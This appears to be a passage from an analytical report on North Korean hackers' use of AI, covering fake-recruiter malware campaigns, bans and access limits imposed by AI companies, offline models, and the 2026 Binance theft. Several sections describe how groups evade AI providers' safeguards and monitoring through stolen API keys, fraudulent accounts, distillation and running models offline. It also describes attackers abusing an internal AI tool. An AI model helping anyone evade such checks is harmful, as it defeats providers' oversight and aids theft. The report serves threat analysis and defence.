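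The method was not new either. By September 2025, fake job offers from North Koreans were so common in the cryptocurrency industry that applicants routinely checked whether recruiters were North Korean. The 25 experts, victims and company representatives interviewed for Reuters' *How North Korean hackers are using fake job offers to steal cryptocurrency* (2025) agreed that the problem was everywhere. A team with the shared malware and an ordinary LinkedIn account could probably have run a similar campaign without AI, though somewhat more slowly and with less polish.

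AI could have helped most with the fake companies. Hutchins suspects that applicants trust a company with a website, advertised jobs and a page of executives far more than a stranger who writes to them on LinkedIn, although he has no figures for either approach. A fake company also takes a lot of work to build, and one suspicious applicant can ruin it. If AI cut the work from two weeks to two days (invented figures), the group could lose a company every month and still have one running most of the time. People did some of the work that a website generator can't do, such as registering a company in Mexico.

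North Korea could have got the same result by assigning more people to build websites. On the published evidence, AI most likely helped the same staff produce more and did not give them a new capability. Nobody can yet quantify that help.

### When the applicants have AI too

The same AI models also helped the job applicants the group targeted, some of whom asked one to check the coding test before running it. According to Hutchins, frontier models could often find the malware easily, and several applicants then publicly exposed the fake recruiters. This ended some of the group's campaigns. Few developers would read through the code by hand for every job application, but an AI model can do it in a minute.

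The hackers responded by running their own tests through American AI models, probably to check whether an applicant's model would flag anything. So at least part of their AI use went into fixing a problem that AI had caused them.

This complicates the idea of uplift, because uplift compares what the group steals with and without AI, and its targets have AI in both cases. Suppose, with invented figures, that the group would steal $10 million if nobody had AI. Applicants who check their tests with AI reduce that to $7 million, and the group's own use of AI raises it to $9 million. The uplift is $2 million, even though the group steals $1 million less than it would if nobody had AI.

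The balance depends on how many applicants check. Hutchins doesn't say how many did, and those who now screen recruiters may already have been the hardest to fool. Thieves who send the same test to many applicants are also more exposed than those who write one for a single target, because one applicant with an AI model can warn the others.

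## Bans, stolen access and models run offline, 2025 to 2026

HexagonalRodent used ChatGPT and Cursor even though American law forbids companies to provide services to North Korea's state hackers. AI companies and governments have several other ways to keep such groups away from the best models, but hackers can get around most of them. Those who lose access can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers.

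### Five limits on access

The leading American AI companies do not offer their models in North Korea, and they watch for users who hide their location. Anthropic can require people to prove their identity if their accounts seem to be resold or used from a country it does not serve, and it bans those who fail. Companies also ban accounts for what people ask. They train their models to refuse some requests, and may run filters that block others before the model answers. Some offer their strongest models only to customers they have vetted. Governments restrict exports of the powerful chips that large models need.

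Most of these limits depend on the model running on its developer's computers. AISI points out that once a developer publishes a model's files, it can no longer monitor how people use them, ban anyone or withdraw the model.

| Limit | Who applies it | Effect on a model run offline |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking users by country | AI company | None |
| Banning accounts | AI company | None |
| Refusals and filters | AI company | Small, because there are no filters and users can often reverse the training |
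| Vetting customers for the strongest models | AI company | Delays hackers until an open-weight model catches up |
| Hardware controls | Governments | Still apply, and matter more |

### Where the limits have held

The clearest case of a ban stopping North Koreans was on October 22, 2024, when members of the false-recruiter campaign opened four Claude accounts. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that its automated checks had immediately banned two of them, and that the hackers then abandoned the other two without sending any prompts. They had connected through internet addresses and domains that other companies had already linked to North Korea, so a more careful team would have been harder to recognize.

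The campaign continued after the ban. Anthropic wrote that the hackers had since compromised more than 140 victims and developed new malware, including OtterCookie, although that program was already in use a month before the ban. The hackers may have switched to another company's model or managed without one. The ban worked, but there is no sign that it reduced the thefts.

Anthropic's strongest models are the Mythos family, which it gives only to selected organizations, and the Fable family, which anyone can use. Its September 2026 review covered misuse of all kinds, not only hacking, and found only one case involving either family. That case was illicit distillation, which means secretly training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities.

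This is encouraging, but Fable 5 came out only in June 2026, so hackers had less than three months to misuse it before the review's cut-off in August. Anthropic could also count only the misuse it detected. And because Fable is open to the public, its record is better evidence about safeguards than about vetting customers.

Better evidence for vetting comes from a criminal who tried to get around it. This Russian speaker, who had previously robbed hotel-booking and financial companies, wanted a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The criminal attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days and tried more than a dozen routes to the model, all of which failed. OpenAI now restricts access in a similar way. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model for finding software flaws, which the company introduced in November 2026 and offered to security teams through a trusted-access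 program.

Safeguards on one model can also push people towards another. Zhipu, the Chinese company that makes the GLM open-weight models, tried to distill Fable's hacking skills but gave up after Anthropic's safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

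### Stolen and resold access

Hacking groups that cannot open their own AI accounts can use other people's. In May 2026 Google reported that state hackers and criminals were getting disguised access to premium AI models, and that their use had moved from experiments to "industrial-scale consumption". Some kept replacing their accounts so that a ban would not interrupt their work. The state-linked groups that Google described doing this were Chinese, and Google gave no figures for the size of the trade.

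Anthropic describes a criminal market in API keys, the codes that let software use a model and charge the cost to an account. Some groups now steal only these keys and sell them to brokers, who supply unauthorized resellers. In every case Anthropic investigated, the thieves had taken the keys from its customers, not from its own systems. The French-speaking activist who broke into 14 organizations ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. A suspected member of ShinyHunters used a key stolen from one victim to attack other companies for about three weeks.

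The best figures on scale concern Chinese AI companies, which Anthropic accuses of using Claude without permission, mostly to train their own models. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China.

| Company | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 5,000 in one of two pools | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Over 23 million, May to July |
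| DeepSeek | No figure | Over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu | 273 | Over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | Over 400,000 in 20 days |

Anthropic competes with these companies and stands to gain from the accusation, but the figures still suggest that a country block does little to stop someone determined to get past it. A hacking group also needs far less access than an AI company. If APT45 had sent 10,000 prompts (an invented figure) through the same networks, that would have been one for every 15,000 of Alibaba's. Anthropic looks partly for irregular activity, and so few prompts would give it little to notice.

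Bans may not last long either. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave life scientists in blocked countries covert access to American models, but the operator was back within days. The platform had also begun using a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse.

Anthropic does not link any of the stolen keys to North Korea. But a stolen key would suit a sanctioned group, which could use it without a bank account or a willing seller. North Korean hackers posing as recruiters already steal passwords from the computers of software developers, who are among the people most likely to have AI keys.

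Customers in this market take risks too. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly supplied a different model, and stole its customers' login details. Chinese AI services aren't necessarily private either. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some requests to Claude without telling the customers who made them. In one case this exposed working passwords for a Russian government database to an American company. An intelligence agency that wants to search stolen documents with AI therefore has good reasons to run the model on its own machines.

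### What Genians found on Kimsuky's servers

In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians published detailed evidence that Kimsuky was trying to do this. Genians had spent months analyzing logs from the servers that the hackers used to control infected computers. The hackers also used these servers to develop malware, manage stolen data and experiment with AI, so the logs recorded much of their own work, including file and program names and text that people had typed or copied.

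Genians attributes the activity to Kimsuky mainly because the methods match the group's earlier campaigns. The people typing also kept to North Korean spellings, even when correcting a word. One log listed the computer's maker as Arirang, a North Korean brand of phones and tablets, but Genians does not treat this as conclusive.

The hackers had installed Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, three programs for running AI models on one's own computer. All three are ordinary products with many legitimate users. The evidence of what the hackers did with these and other AI tools varies a good deal.

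| Tool | What Genians found | How far the use had got |
|---|---|---|
| Msty | The installer and the part that runs models | Installed |
| Ollama | Files that the program creates when it first starts | Installed and started |
| GPT4All | A database that it creates when someone sets it up to search documents | Installed and configured |
| Speech-to-text software | Downloaded files and a Korean tutorial | Collected, perhaps studied |
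| Components for building AI agents | Downloaded files | Collected |
| ChatGPT | A question pasted into its web page | Used for technical help |
| Cursor | Files open in the program, including one from a malware test | Used while preparing attacks |
| AI tools that Genians could not identify | Documents sent to targets | Used in real attacks |

Genians concludes that the group "built and operated" the three offline environments, but its evidence that anyone worked with them is thin. It publishes no prompts or answers from the offline models and doesn't name the models the hackers ran. Msty can also connect to hosted services such as ChatGPT and Claude, so installing it doesn't prove that the hackers wanted to work offline. The tools they are known to have used, ChatGPT and Cursor, both belong to American companies.

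Genians found AI-made documents in Kimsuky attacks on cryptocurrency and financial firms, but did not find that an offline model had produced them. The Block's *North Korea's Kimsuky integrates AI into cyberattacks targeting crypto and finance* (2026) went further than this evidence, reporting that the group was using local AI systems in such attacks.

The files give a fairly good idea of what the hackers wanted. GPT4All's document search finds relevant passages in a user's own files, and the model answers from them. This would help a spying agency that steals more than its staff can read. The speech-to-text software could help in the same way with recorded calls and meetings. Genians thinks the hackers may eventually use both on stolen material, though it does not say which documents the GPT4All database covered.

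One hacker typed a request to search some data thoroughly for cryptocurrency wallet details and Gmail accounts, then translated it into English. The request reads like an instruction to an AI model, but the logs do not record where it was sent. If it was meant for a model, it is the best sign that the group wanted AI help sorting stolen information, whether or not the model ran offline.

The hackers also collected components for adding AI to programs they wrote themselves, including some for agents that plan several steps and use tools. Other components connect programs to OpenAI's hosted models, so the group does not seem to have settled on working offline. Much of its reading was introductory Korean web pages on subjects such as how to use a language model in a particular programming language. Genians judged that the group was still learning how to fit existing models into its attacks.

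Genians found no sign that Kimsuky had trained its own model. The logs contained neither the large datasets that training requires nor the files it produces. The group could have trained one on computers that Genians never saw, but it had little reason to. Existing open-weight models can already summarize documents and write code, and a group reading beginners' tutorials is unlikely to improve on them.

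### AI in live attacks

Genians has much better evidence that Kimsuky uses AI to make decoys, the harmless-looking documents that open on a victim's screen while malware installs itself. In its August 10 report, it inferred this from signs such as repeated layouts and emojis in the headings of investment documents. For a second study, *Kimsuky Uses the AI Agent 'opencode' to Create Decoys*, Genians examined 13 malicious files from attacks between August 11 and 19 and found 11 different decoys on the servers behind them. Four listed opencode, a publicly available AI coding agent, as the program that made them.

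All four opencode documents had the same creation time, to the second, which suggests the hackers produced them in one batch. They also contained dates and amounts still marked as placeholders, so it seems nobody checked them properly. Another four decoys came from an automated process that people often use with AI, but this is weaker evidence of AI use because ordinary scripts use the same process. Since opencode works with models from many developers, the documents do not show whether the model behind them was hosted or offline.

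Before 2026 the group often used genuine documents stolen from earlier victims as decoys. These were presumably more convincing than a notice with unfilled placeholders, but the hackers could only use what they had stolen. With AI they can produce a document on any subject. Kimsuky's decoys used to be mainly about diplomacy, security and academic work, but by August they also covered insurance premiums, loan interest and instructions for shops.

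This counts as uplift if the documents fooled people the old ones would not have. Genians does not report how many people opened them or what the hackers took. It says the rest of the attack method had changed little in years. The case shows that a North Korean group has used AI in real attacks, but not that any of them succeeded because of it.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

A group that runs models offline has to use weaker ones. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, dated December 3, Raschka (2026) put the newest Kimi model, K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

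Those figures are for general ability, and the gap in hacking looks somewhat wider. In July AISI put it at four to seven months. In October Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 scored highest among open-weight models, at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. American government testers at CAISI had found its predecessor, GLM-5.2, significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models, although it was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out.

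Six months is a long time in AI, but whether it matters depends on the task. A 2025 model can translate an email into Spanish or summarize a stolen report well enough that a better one would add little, and transcribing recorded speech doesn't require a frontier model. Kimsuky seems to have had these tasks in mind, so it would lose little by doing them offline.

In a long attack, small weaknesses add up. A hypothetical model that gets each of 32 steps right 99 percent of the time, and cannot retry, would complete the attack about 72 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it would succeed about 19 percent of the time. Real agents do retry, which narrows the difference. On AISI's simulated company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until the eleventh of the 32 steps and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether it lacked the hacking skill or the ability to keep a long plan on track.

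The gap also matters when attackers are racing defenders. If a company uses the best closed model to find and fix a flaw in April, a hacker whose offline model finds the same flaw in October is too late to use it against customers who have installed the fix. For this reason AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. The delay would matter to a group looking for zero-days, but Kimsuky's document work involves no such race.

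These estimates compare the best models of each kind, but a sanctioned group may not be able to run the best open-weight models, which are generally too large for an ordinary office computer. A group limited to small models would be more than six or seven months behind. Kimsuky's hackers had collected software for running models on graphics chips, so they probably had suitable chips or hoped to get them, but Genians does not report which. A group without the chips could rent a powerful server, but its work would then be back on someone else's machine. Two of the August decoys carried a default user name common on Microsoft's rented cloud computers, which suggests that Kimsuky can get such servers.

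Hardware may become less of an obstacle as smaller models improve. CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (2026) reported in August that researchers were increasingly worried about cheaper, more efficient models.

Distillation is another way for abilities to spread from closed models to open ones. Zhipu ran a campaign to copy the hacking skills of American models shortly before it released GLM-5.3. Nobody outside Zhipu knows how much the campaign contributed to the model. If it contributed a lot, a hacker whom Anthropic has banned could still benefit from Claude's abilities, without Claude's safeguards.

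### Whether restrictions are worth having

Some commentators think that open-weight models make restrictions on the strongest closed models pointless. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that freely available models had closed the gap with the frontier, but later measurements suggest that this was too strong. A half-year delay helps people fixing software if they use the time.

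American policy has so far concentrated on closed models. In August The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models did not seem to cover open ones. But open models also help defenders. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

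Restrictions on the best AI models probably do more to slow North Korea's search for new software flaws than to hinder its fake recruiters or its processing of stolen documents. Its hackers have usually broken in by deceiving people, so much of their work is the kind these restrictions hinder least.

### What the AI companies would stop seeing

If North Korean groups move their AI use offline, AI companies' reports will cover less of it. As a hypothetical example, suppose a group sends 10,000 prompts to an American AI company in one year. The next year it doubles its use of AI but runs three-quarters of it offline. The company would see 5,000 prompts and might conclude that the group had lost interest or that its own safeguards were working.

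The work that companies could still see would also be unrepresentative. Groups have the most reason to keep buying or stealing access to the best hosted models for hard tasks, such as the research on software flaws for which APT45 sent thousands of prompts. They can easily move translation, decoys and document searches to offline models. Company reports would then show a growing share of advanced attacks even if hackers' interests had not changed.

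Among the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking, requests for help with preparing attacks became less common over the year. Some of these requests may have moved to models that Anthropic cannot see, though its data could not show whether they had.

Evidence from the hackers' own servers can fill only part of the gap. Genians could see which programs Kimsuky had installed and a little of what people typed, whereas an AI company would have had every question and answer. Genians saw that much only because the hackers had kept their AI experiments on the same servers they attacked from, a mistake a more careful group could easily avoid.

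## The large thefts of April to October 2026

If hackers start using AI where AI companies can't see it, investigators will have to rely more on evidence from victims. By October 30, 2026, North Korea's hackers had stolen about $7.4 billion in cryptocurrency that year, according to TRM Labs, including $6.36 billion from one exchange, Binance. They stole the Binance money in a single day, and it was almost as much as they had stolen in all their earlier thefts since 2017. Many people credited AI for the thefts, but the evidence for this varies in quality.

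### Drift, KelpDAO and Bitget

Two thefts in April made up much of what North Korea stole in the first four months of the year. The victims, Drift and KelpDAO, run decentralized finance services, in which software on a blockchain holds and moves customers' coins. In *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, Greig (2026) puts the Drift loss at $290 million and says the thieves used fake companies.

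Bitget, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost $387 million in September, according to *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026). TRM's totals suggest a loss closer to $350 million, which is what remains of the $9.1 billion it attributes to five thefts after subtracting the other four (Binance, Bybit, Ronin and DMM). Donnelly writes that the thieves robbed Bitget "the same way" as Binance, by getting the exchange's own systems to approve the transfers.

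| Theft | Amount | Blamed on North Korea by | Reported role for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift, April | $290 million | TRM Labs | Suspected |
| KelpDAO, April | At most about $400 million | TRM Labs | Suspected |
| Bitget, September | $350–387 million | TRM Labs, Donnelly | None reported |
| Binance, October | $6.3 billion | FBI, Secret Service, TRM Labs | Suspected; the thieves also abused Binance's own AI tool |

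KelpDAO lost at most what remains of TRM's $7.4 billion total after subtracting the other three thefts. That remainder also includes every smaller North Korean theft of the year, so the actual loss was probably lower.

The strongest claim about AI's role in the April thefts comes from the weakest source. According to OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, AI systems enabled the attacks on Drift, KelpDAO and the wallet company Zerion. But an AI model wrote that entry from press coverage, and the OECD warns that the database does not represent its official views. A second AI-written entry, OECD's *North Korean Hackers Use AI-Enhanced Social Engineering to Steal $100K from Zerion* (2026), calls AI central to that theft. Even if both entries are right, AI use can't explain why some thefts are so much larger than others, because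 the thieves took about 2,900 times as much from Drift as from Zerion.

TRM's analysts, who had studied the April thefts, only speculated about AI's role in them. They described weeks of targeted manipulation, and researchers also cited face-to-face meetings between the hackers and their targets. AI can help someone prepare for these meetings but can't attend them in person.

### How the thieves got into Binance

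Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, published an incident report on November 3 that traces the theft to June, when an engineer on its wallet team searched online for a popular AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered version. Binance detected the infection, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but by then the attackers had learned what he was responsible for and whom he worked with (Constantin 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

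In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job. Someone on a recruitment platform claimed to be a project director at a company that did not exist. The engineer went through several rounds of interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, and then downloaded a coding test that contained malware. Binance's security software missed it, and the attackers removed traces of how they had got in.

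On October 20 they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to send their own instructions to the service that approves payments from Binance's hot wallets.

Exchanges let software approve such payments because customers expect to withdraw their money at once. A single Binance wallet has processed more than 31 million transactions, Donnelly writes. Binance's system signed the transfers automatically, so the thieves did not need to steal the private keys or deceive a person into approving anything.

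Within four minutes the thieves had taken 233 million XRP coins from five hot wallets. The first transfers came to almost $400 million. Binance received an alert and began to investigate, but the thieves then took $1.4 billion in bitcoin, and about 50 further transactions brought the total to $6.34 billion. Binance said it lost time because it had to work out how to revoke the attackers' access during the theft.

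Most of the money left in about 20 minutes, but unauthorized withdrawals continued for nearly four hours, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026). The shorter figure is more useful for judging how fast the thieves could move money, and the longer one for judging how long Binance took to shut them out.

Binance has an interest in presenting the attack as sophisticated, since that makes its own failures look more excusable. Its account has also changed since its first statement, the *Security Incident Update* of October 30, in which it suspected a single engineer's laptop. By November 3 it was describing several compromised computers and an earlier infection. It has hired a security company to check the findings, so some details may change again.

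### Five months or 36 hours

Sabin reports that TRM found the hackers began preparing only 36 hours before the attack. This can be consistent with Binance's figure of five months because TRM looks for evidence on blockchains, which show when someone sets up addresses to receive stolen coins but don't record fake job interviews.

A third estimate comes from the Security Alliance, a group of cryptocurrency security researchers, which dates the attackers' access to Binance's systems to September, according to EconoTimes' *SEAL Dates Binance Intrusion to September, About Eight Weeks Before Breach* (2026). That date also fits Binance's account, because Binance cut off the attackers' access to the June computer and found they had taken only information.

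| Length | What it measures |
|---|---|
| About five months | From the first infected computer to the theft |
| About eight weeks | From the false job interview to the theft |
| Nine days | From control of the wallet developers' systems to the theft |
| 36 hours | Preparations visible on blockchains |
| About 20 minutes | The time in which most of the money left |

The operation was slow, like the group's earlier thefts. Only the last two stages, the blockchain preparations and the transfers, were quick, and neither required much human judgement on the day. The 36 hours did not cover the whole operation, so they do not show that North Korean hackers had become much faster or that AI had sped them up.

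### The FBI's attribution and the frozen money

On October 31 the FBI blamed the theft on North Korea and its TraderTraitor group. It had investigated with the Secret Service and the US tax agency's criminal investigators (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). A day earlier, TRM had linked the theft to the same group with "high confidence" (Stone 2026, *FBI Says North Korea's TraderTraitor Hacked Binance*).

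As it did after the Bybit theft, the FBI published a list of addresses that it says the group controls and asked companies to block transactions connected to them. The tracing of the coins is again better evidence of who carried out the theft than the method, which another gang could copy.

On November 2, Kim Yo Jong, Kim Jong Un's sister and a senior party official, denied that North Korea had any role in the theft and called the accusation "absurd". She also accused the United States of confiscating stolen cryptocurrency. Her denial is very weak evidence that North Korea was not involved, because it would have denied the theft either way.

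Some of the stolen coins were stablecoins, which are tied to the value of the dollar and can be frozen by the companies that issue them. Two of those companies, Tether and Circle, froze more than $2.3 billion within an hour of the alarm, according to *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (Chowdhary, 2026). Binance estimated on October 30 that its partners had frozen about $3 billion, and by November 3 it put the amount frozen or intercepted at about $2.85 billion.

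That leaves the thieves with at most about $3.5 billion, or 55 percent of what they took. They converted most of the stolen assets into ether, according to *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026), which makes sense because ether has no issuer that can freeze it. Eric Jardine of Chainalysis told Sabin that investigators might still recover some of the remaining money if it passes through exchanges that act quickly enough.

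Because of the freeze, the harm to Binance and the gain to North Korea now differ by almost $3 billion, which matters for measuring uplift. Even so, $3.5 billion would be more than twice what the thieves took from Bybit.

### AI in the headlines

News coverage of the Binance theft mixed three claims: that the thieves used AI to research and deceive people, that they used it to move the money, and that they abused an AI tool belonging to Binance. The evidence for each is different, and only the third comes from Binance's investigation.

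Outside experts interviewed by Bloomberg thought the hackers might be using AI models to study targets, find weaknesses and trick employees. They based this on the growing complexity and precision of recent attacks. The headline of *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) presents the claim as fact, but the article makes clear that nobody has confirmed it.

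They are probably right that someone in the group used AI at some point, since Google had already caught TraderTraitor using Gemini in 2025. But precision is poor evidence of AI use. The attackers chose their targets well at Binance at least partly because they had learned from the June infection who worked on the wallets. They also needed to deceive only one engineer, over several interviews, and a state that has run false recruitment for years could assign him a good English speaker.

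Better evidence may exist. If the engineer or the recruitment platform kept the messages, investigators could compare them with accounts that AI companies have banned. A recording of the video call, if anyone made one, might show whether the chief executive was a deepfake or a person playing a part.

There is much better evidence that the thieves automated the transfers and the laundering. Jardine said the transactions were too frequent and too large for a person to have approved, and concluded that "it had to have been done by a computer". Chainalysis also thinks the hackers used automation throughout the theft, including to destroy evidence. Binance's chief executive, Richard Teng, said the attackers had used a "self-destruct mechanism" to erase their tools as they went.

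An ordinary program can do all of this. The security company Elliptic counted about 40,000 transactions through some 12,000 wallets on 11 blockchains, with the money moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. At that pace, 12,000 wallets take about three and a half days, roughly the time between the theft and Elliptic's count. A simple script could work much faster. The thieves who robbed Atomic Wallet had already automated their laundering in 2023, and Binance uses software to approve payments around the clock.

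AI might have helped someone write those scripts, or helped the launderers choose new routes when companies froze their coins. Either would be hard to detect on a blockchain, where a transfer looks the same whether a person or an AI planned it. Evidence that a model was involved would have to include a response to an unexpected problem that was too fast for a person and too specific for a script written in advance.

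The abuse of Binance's internal AI tool is the best documented of the three claims, because Binance reported it. The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026) identifies the tool as Binance's in the article but not in the headline. Constantin's first article, summarizing the incident report, describes the hackers using the tool to take control of Binance's wallets. More precisely, they used it to reach two developers' systems and moved the money nine days later with stolen credentials.

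This is a weakness in Binance's systems rather than help from the attackers' own model. A group with no AI of its own could have abused the same tool. Binance's list of the attackers' techniques mentions AI only once, as "compromised internal AI tooling", between malicious downloads and infected computers. AI companies' restrictions on North Korean users would not have helped, because the tool was already inside Binance and presumably had legitimate access to its systems.

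The thieves benefited from an AI system in a loose sense, which should worry other companies. An internal AI tool is most useful to employees when it can reach many systems, but that access also makes it useful to an intruder. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a security expert treats the theft as a warning about AI in the workplace. But it is unclear how much the tool mattered at Binance, because the hackers already controlled an engineer's computer and might have reached his colleagues through another shared system.

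Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blamed the staff instead. "Vibe coding" means describing a program to an AI model in ordinary language and letting it write the code. The headline rests mainly on the June infection, in which the engineer wanted an AI coding tool and got malware. However, the thieves got in through the computer of the engineer who had been looking for a job.

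### What the 2026 total can show

North Korea stole nearly five times as much in the first ten months of 2026 as in all of 2025, though the size of the change depends on which thefts one leaves out. The simplest argument for a large uplift is that this rise came just as AI models were becoming much better at hacking. Ari Redbord of TRM called the Binance theft "an inflection point".

| Thefts counted | 2025 | 2026, to October 30 | Change |
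|---|---|---|---|
| All | Over $1.5 billion (TRM) | $7.4 billion (TRM) | Nearly five times as much |
| All except Binance | Over $1.5 billion (TRM) | $1.04 billion (TRM) | Down by about a third |
| All except Binance and Bybit | About $560 million (Chainalysis) | $1.04 billion (TRM) | Up by about 86% |
| All except Binance, Bybit and Bitget | About $560 million (Chainalysis) | About $690 million (TRM) | Up by about 23% |

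Subtracting only the Binance theft is unfair to 2026, because it removes the largest theft from one year but not the other. The third row is a fairer comparison, although it combines figures from two trackers. TRM attributes fewer thefts to North Korea than Chainalysis does, so TRM's figures alone would show a larger rise. The 2026 total also covers only ten months.

North Korea's takings outside the biggest theft of each year probably rose. AI could explain the rise, but so could more staff or richer targets. A single theft accounts for most of the rise in the third row, and the thieves used the same method at Binance five weeks later. One team that found a way to exploit how exchanges approve payments could have carried out both thefts without AI.

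TRM also found that North Korea accounted for 85 percent of the cryptocurrency that hackers stole in 2026, up from 7 percent in 2020. Without the Binance theft, the 2026 share falls to roughly 44 percent. It was 76 percent in the first four months of the year, when the Drift and KelpDAO thefts dominated a much smaller total. Because single thefts change the share this much, it is weak evidence of the hackers' skill.

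The timing of the largest thefts is a little more informative. Ronin and Bybit came 35 months apart, and Binance followed Bybit after 20. If AI has let the hackers prepare huge thefts more often, the gaps should shrink. But if such thefts happened at random, once every 35 months on average, the next one would still come within 20 months about 44 percent of the time. The Bitget theft makes the recent pace look faster, since two of the five thefts behind most of TRM's total came in September and October 2026. It would take several more years of thefts on that scale to rule out luck.

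The totals are also poor evidence of how much AI helps less skilled hackers. The *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* (2026), by the blockchain security company Beosin, excludes minor phishing losses and counts only stolen assets that Beosin could trace on a blockchain. Such counts are most likely to miss thefts by groups like HexagonalRodent, which steal small amounts from many people.

If Donnelly is right that the thieves used the same method at Bitget and Binance, the two thefts are a rough natural experiment on how much the choice of victim matters. The same group carried out both at about the same time, presumably with access to the same AI, but took 16 to 18 times as much from Binance. Most of that difference is probably due to how much money Binance kept in hot wallets.

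### Binance and Bybit, stage by stage

Comparing the two largest thefts, from Bybit and Binance, is more useful than comparing years, because the FBI blames both on TraderTraitor and investigators have described how each one worked. The Bybit theft happened before AI agents became capable hackers, and the Binance theft happened after.

| Stage | Bybit, February 2025 | Binance, October 2026 | Could AI have mattered? |
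|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right people | A developer at the supplier of Bybit's approval page | Engineers connected to Binance's wallets | Yes, in sorting information about staff |
| Getting in | Social engineering | A tampered developer tool, then a false job interview | Yes, in running many approaches at once |
| Reaching the payment system | The developer's access to the page's code | An infected computer and an internal AI tool | Yes, in understanding unfamiliar systems |
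| Getting approval | A false page deceived the human signers | The signing service approved the thieves' instructions | Perhaps, in writing the instructions |
| Taking the money | One routine transfer from a cold wallet | Many transfers from hot wallets | Little; ordinary software is enough |
| Laundering | Mostly ether into bitcoin | Mostly other coins into ether | Little; the thieves still need brokers |

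Both thefts began with social engineering aimed at one well-placed developer. The biggest difference is that the thieves had to deceive people into approving the transfer at Bybit, while at Binance they only had to get their instructions to a machine. The Binance theft was not obviously harder, and the Bybit theft may even have been more impressive because the thieves emptied a cold wallet.

Gaining access is the stage where AI could have helped most by increasing the number of attempts. Binance said it had stopped 57 other attempts by North Korean hackers in 2026, or more than one a week. They included false job offers, malware disguised as developer tools and malicious video-conferencing software. Extra attempts usually reach poorer victims, but these all targeted one very rich company, so each was worth as much to the hackers as the last.

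Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of getting the hackers in, a figure invented for illustration. With 57 attempts, they would have about a 44 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If AI let the same staff make 114 attempts, that chance would rise to about 68 percent. When a single success is worth billions of dollars, this increase would help the hackers enormously, even though the attempts were no more skillful.

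Nobody has published the figures needed to test whether AI raised the number of attempts. Binance hasn't said how many it stopped in 2024 or 2025, and if the number was about the same then, AI probably had little effect on it. A rise could also reflect better detection, and the attempts may not all have come from TraderTraitor.

Understanding Binance's systems is the other stage where a model could have saved the thieves a lot of time. They had about eight weeks after the September infection to learn how the exchange approved payments, and only nine days after they took over the wallet developers' systems. A decade earlier, the hackers who robbed Bangladesh's central bank spent about a year on the operation. An AI agent can read unfamiliar code much faster than a person. But by 2026 the same group had spent years studying exchanges, and if it did rob Bitget by the same method in September,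 it had also practised recently.

Binance may have useful evidence about this stage. If its internal AI tool logged requests and the attackers did not erase the log, investigators could see what the attackers asked for and how well they already understood the systems. Confused questions would suggest that the tool gave them knowledge they lacked, while a few precise requests would suggest that they needed only its access.

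The speed of the laundering should provide another test. Chainalysis found that laundering took about 45 days after earlier major thefts, so the Binance money would be laundered by about mid-December. The thieves had more than twice as much to launder as after Bybit. Finishing much sooner would therefore suggest that the process had improved, but Chinese brokers having more cash would explain that at least as well as AI.
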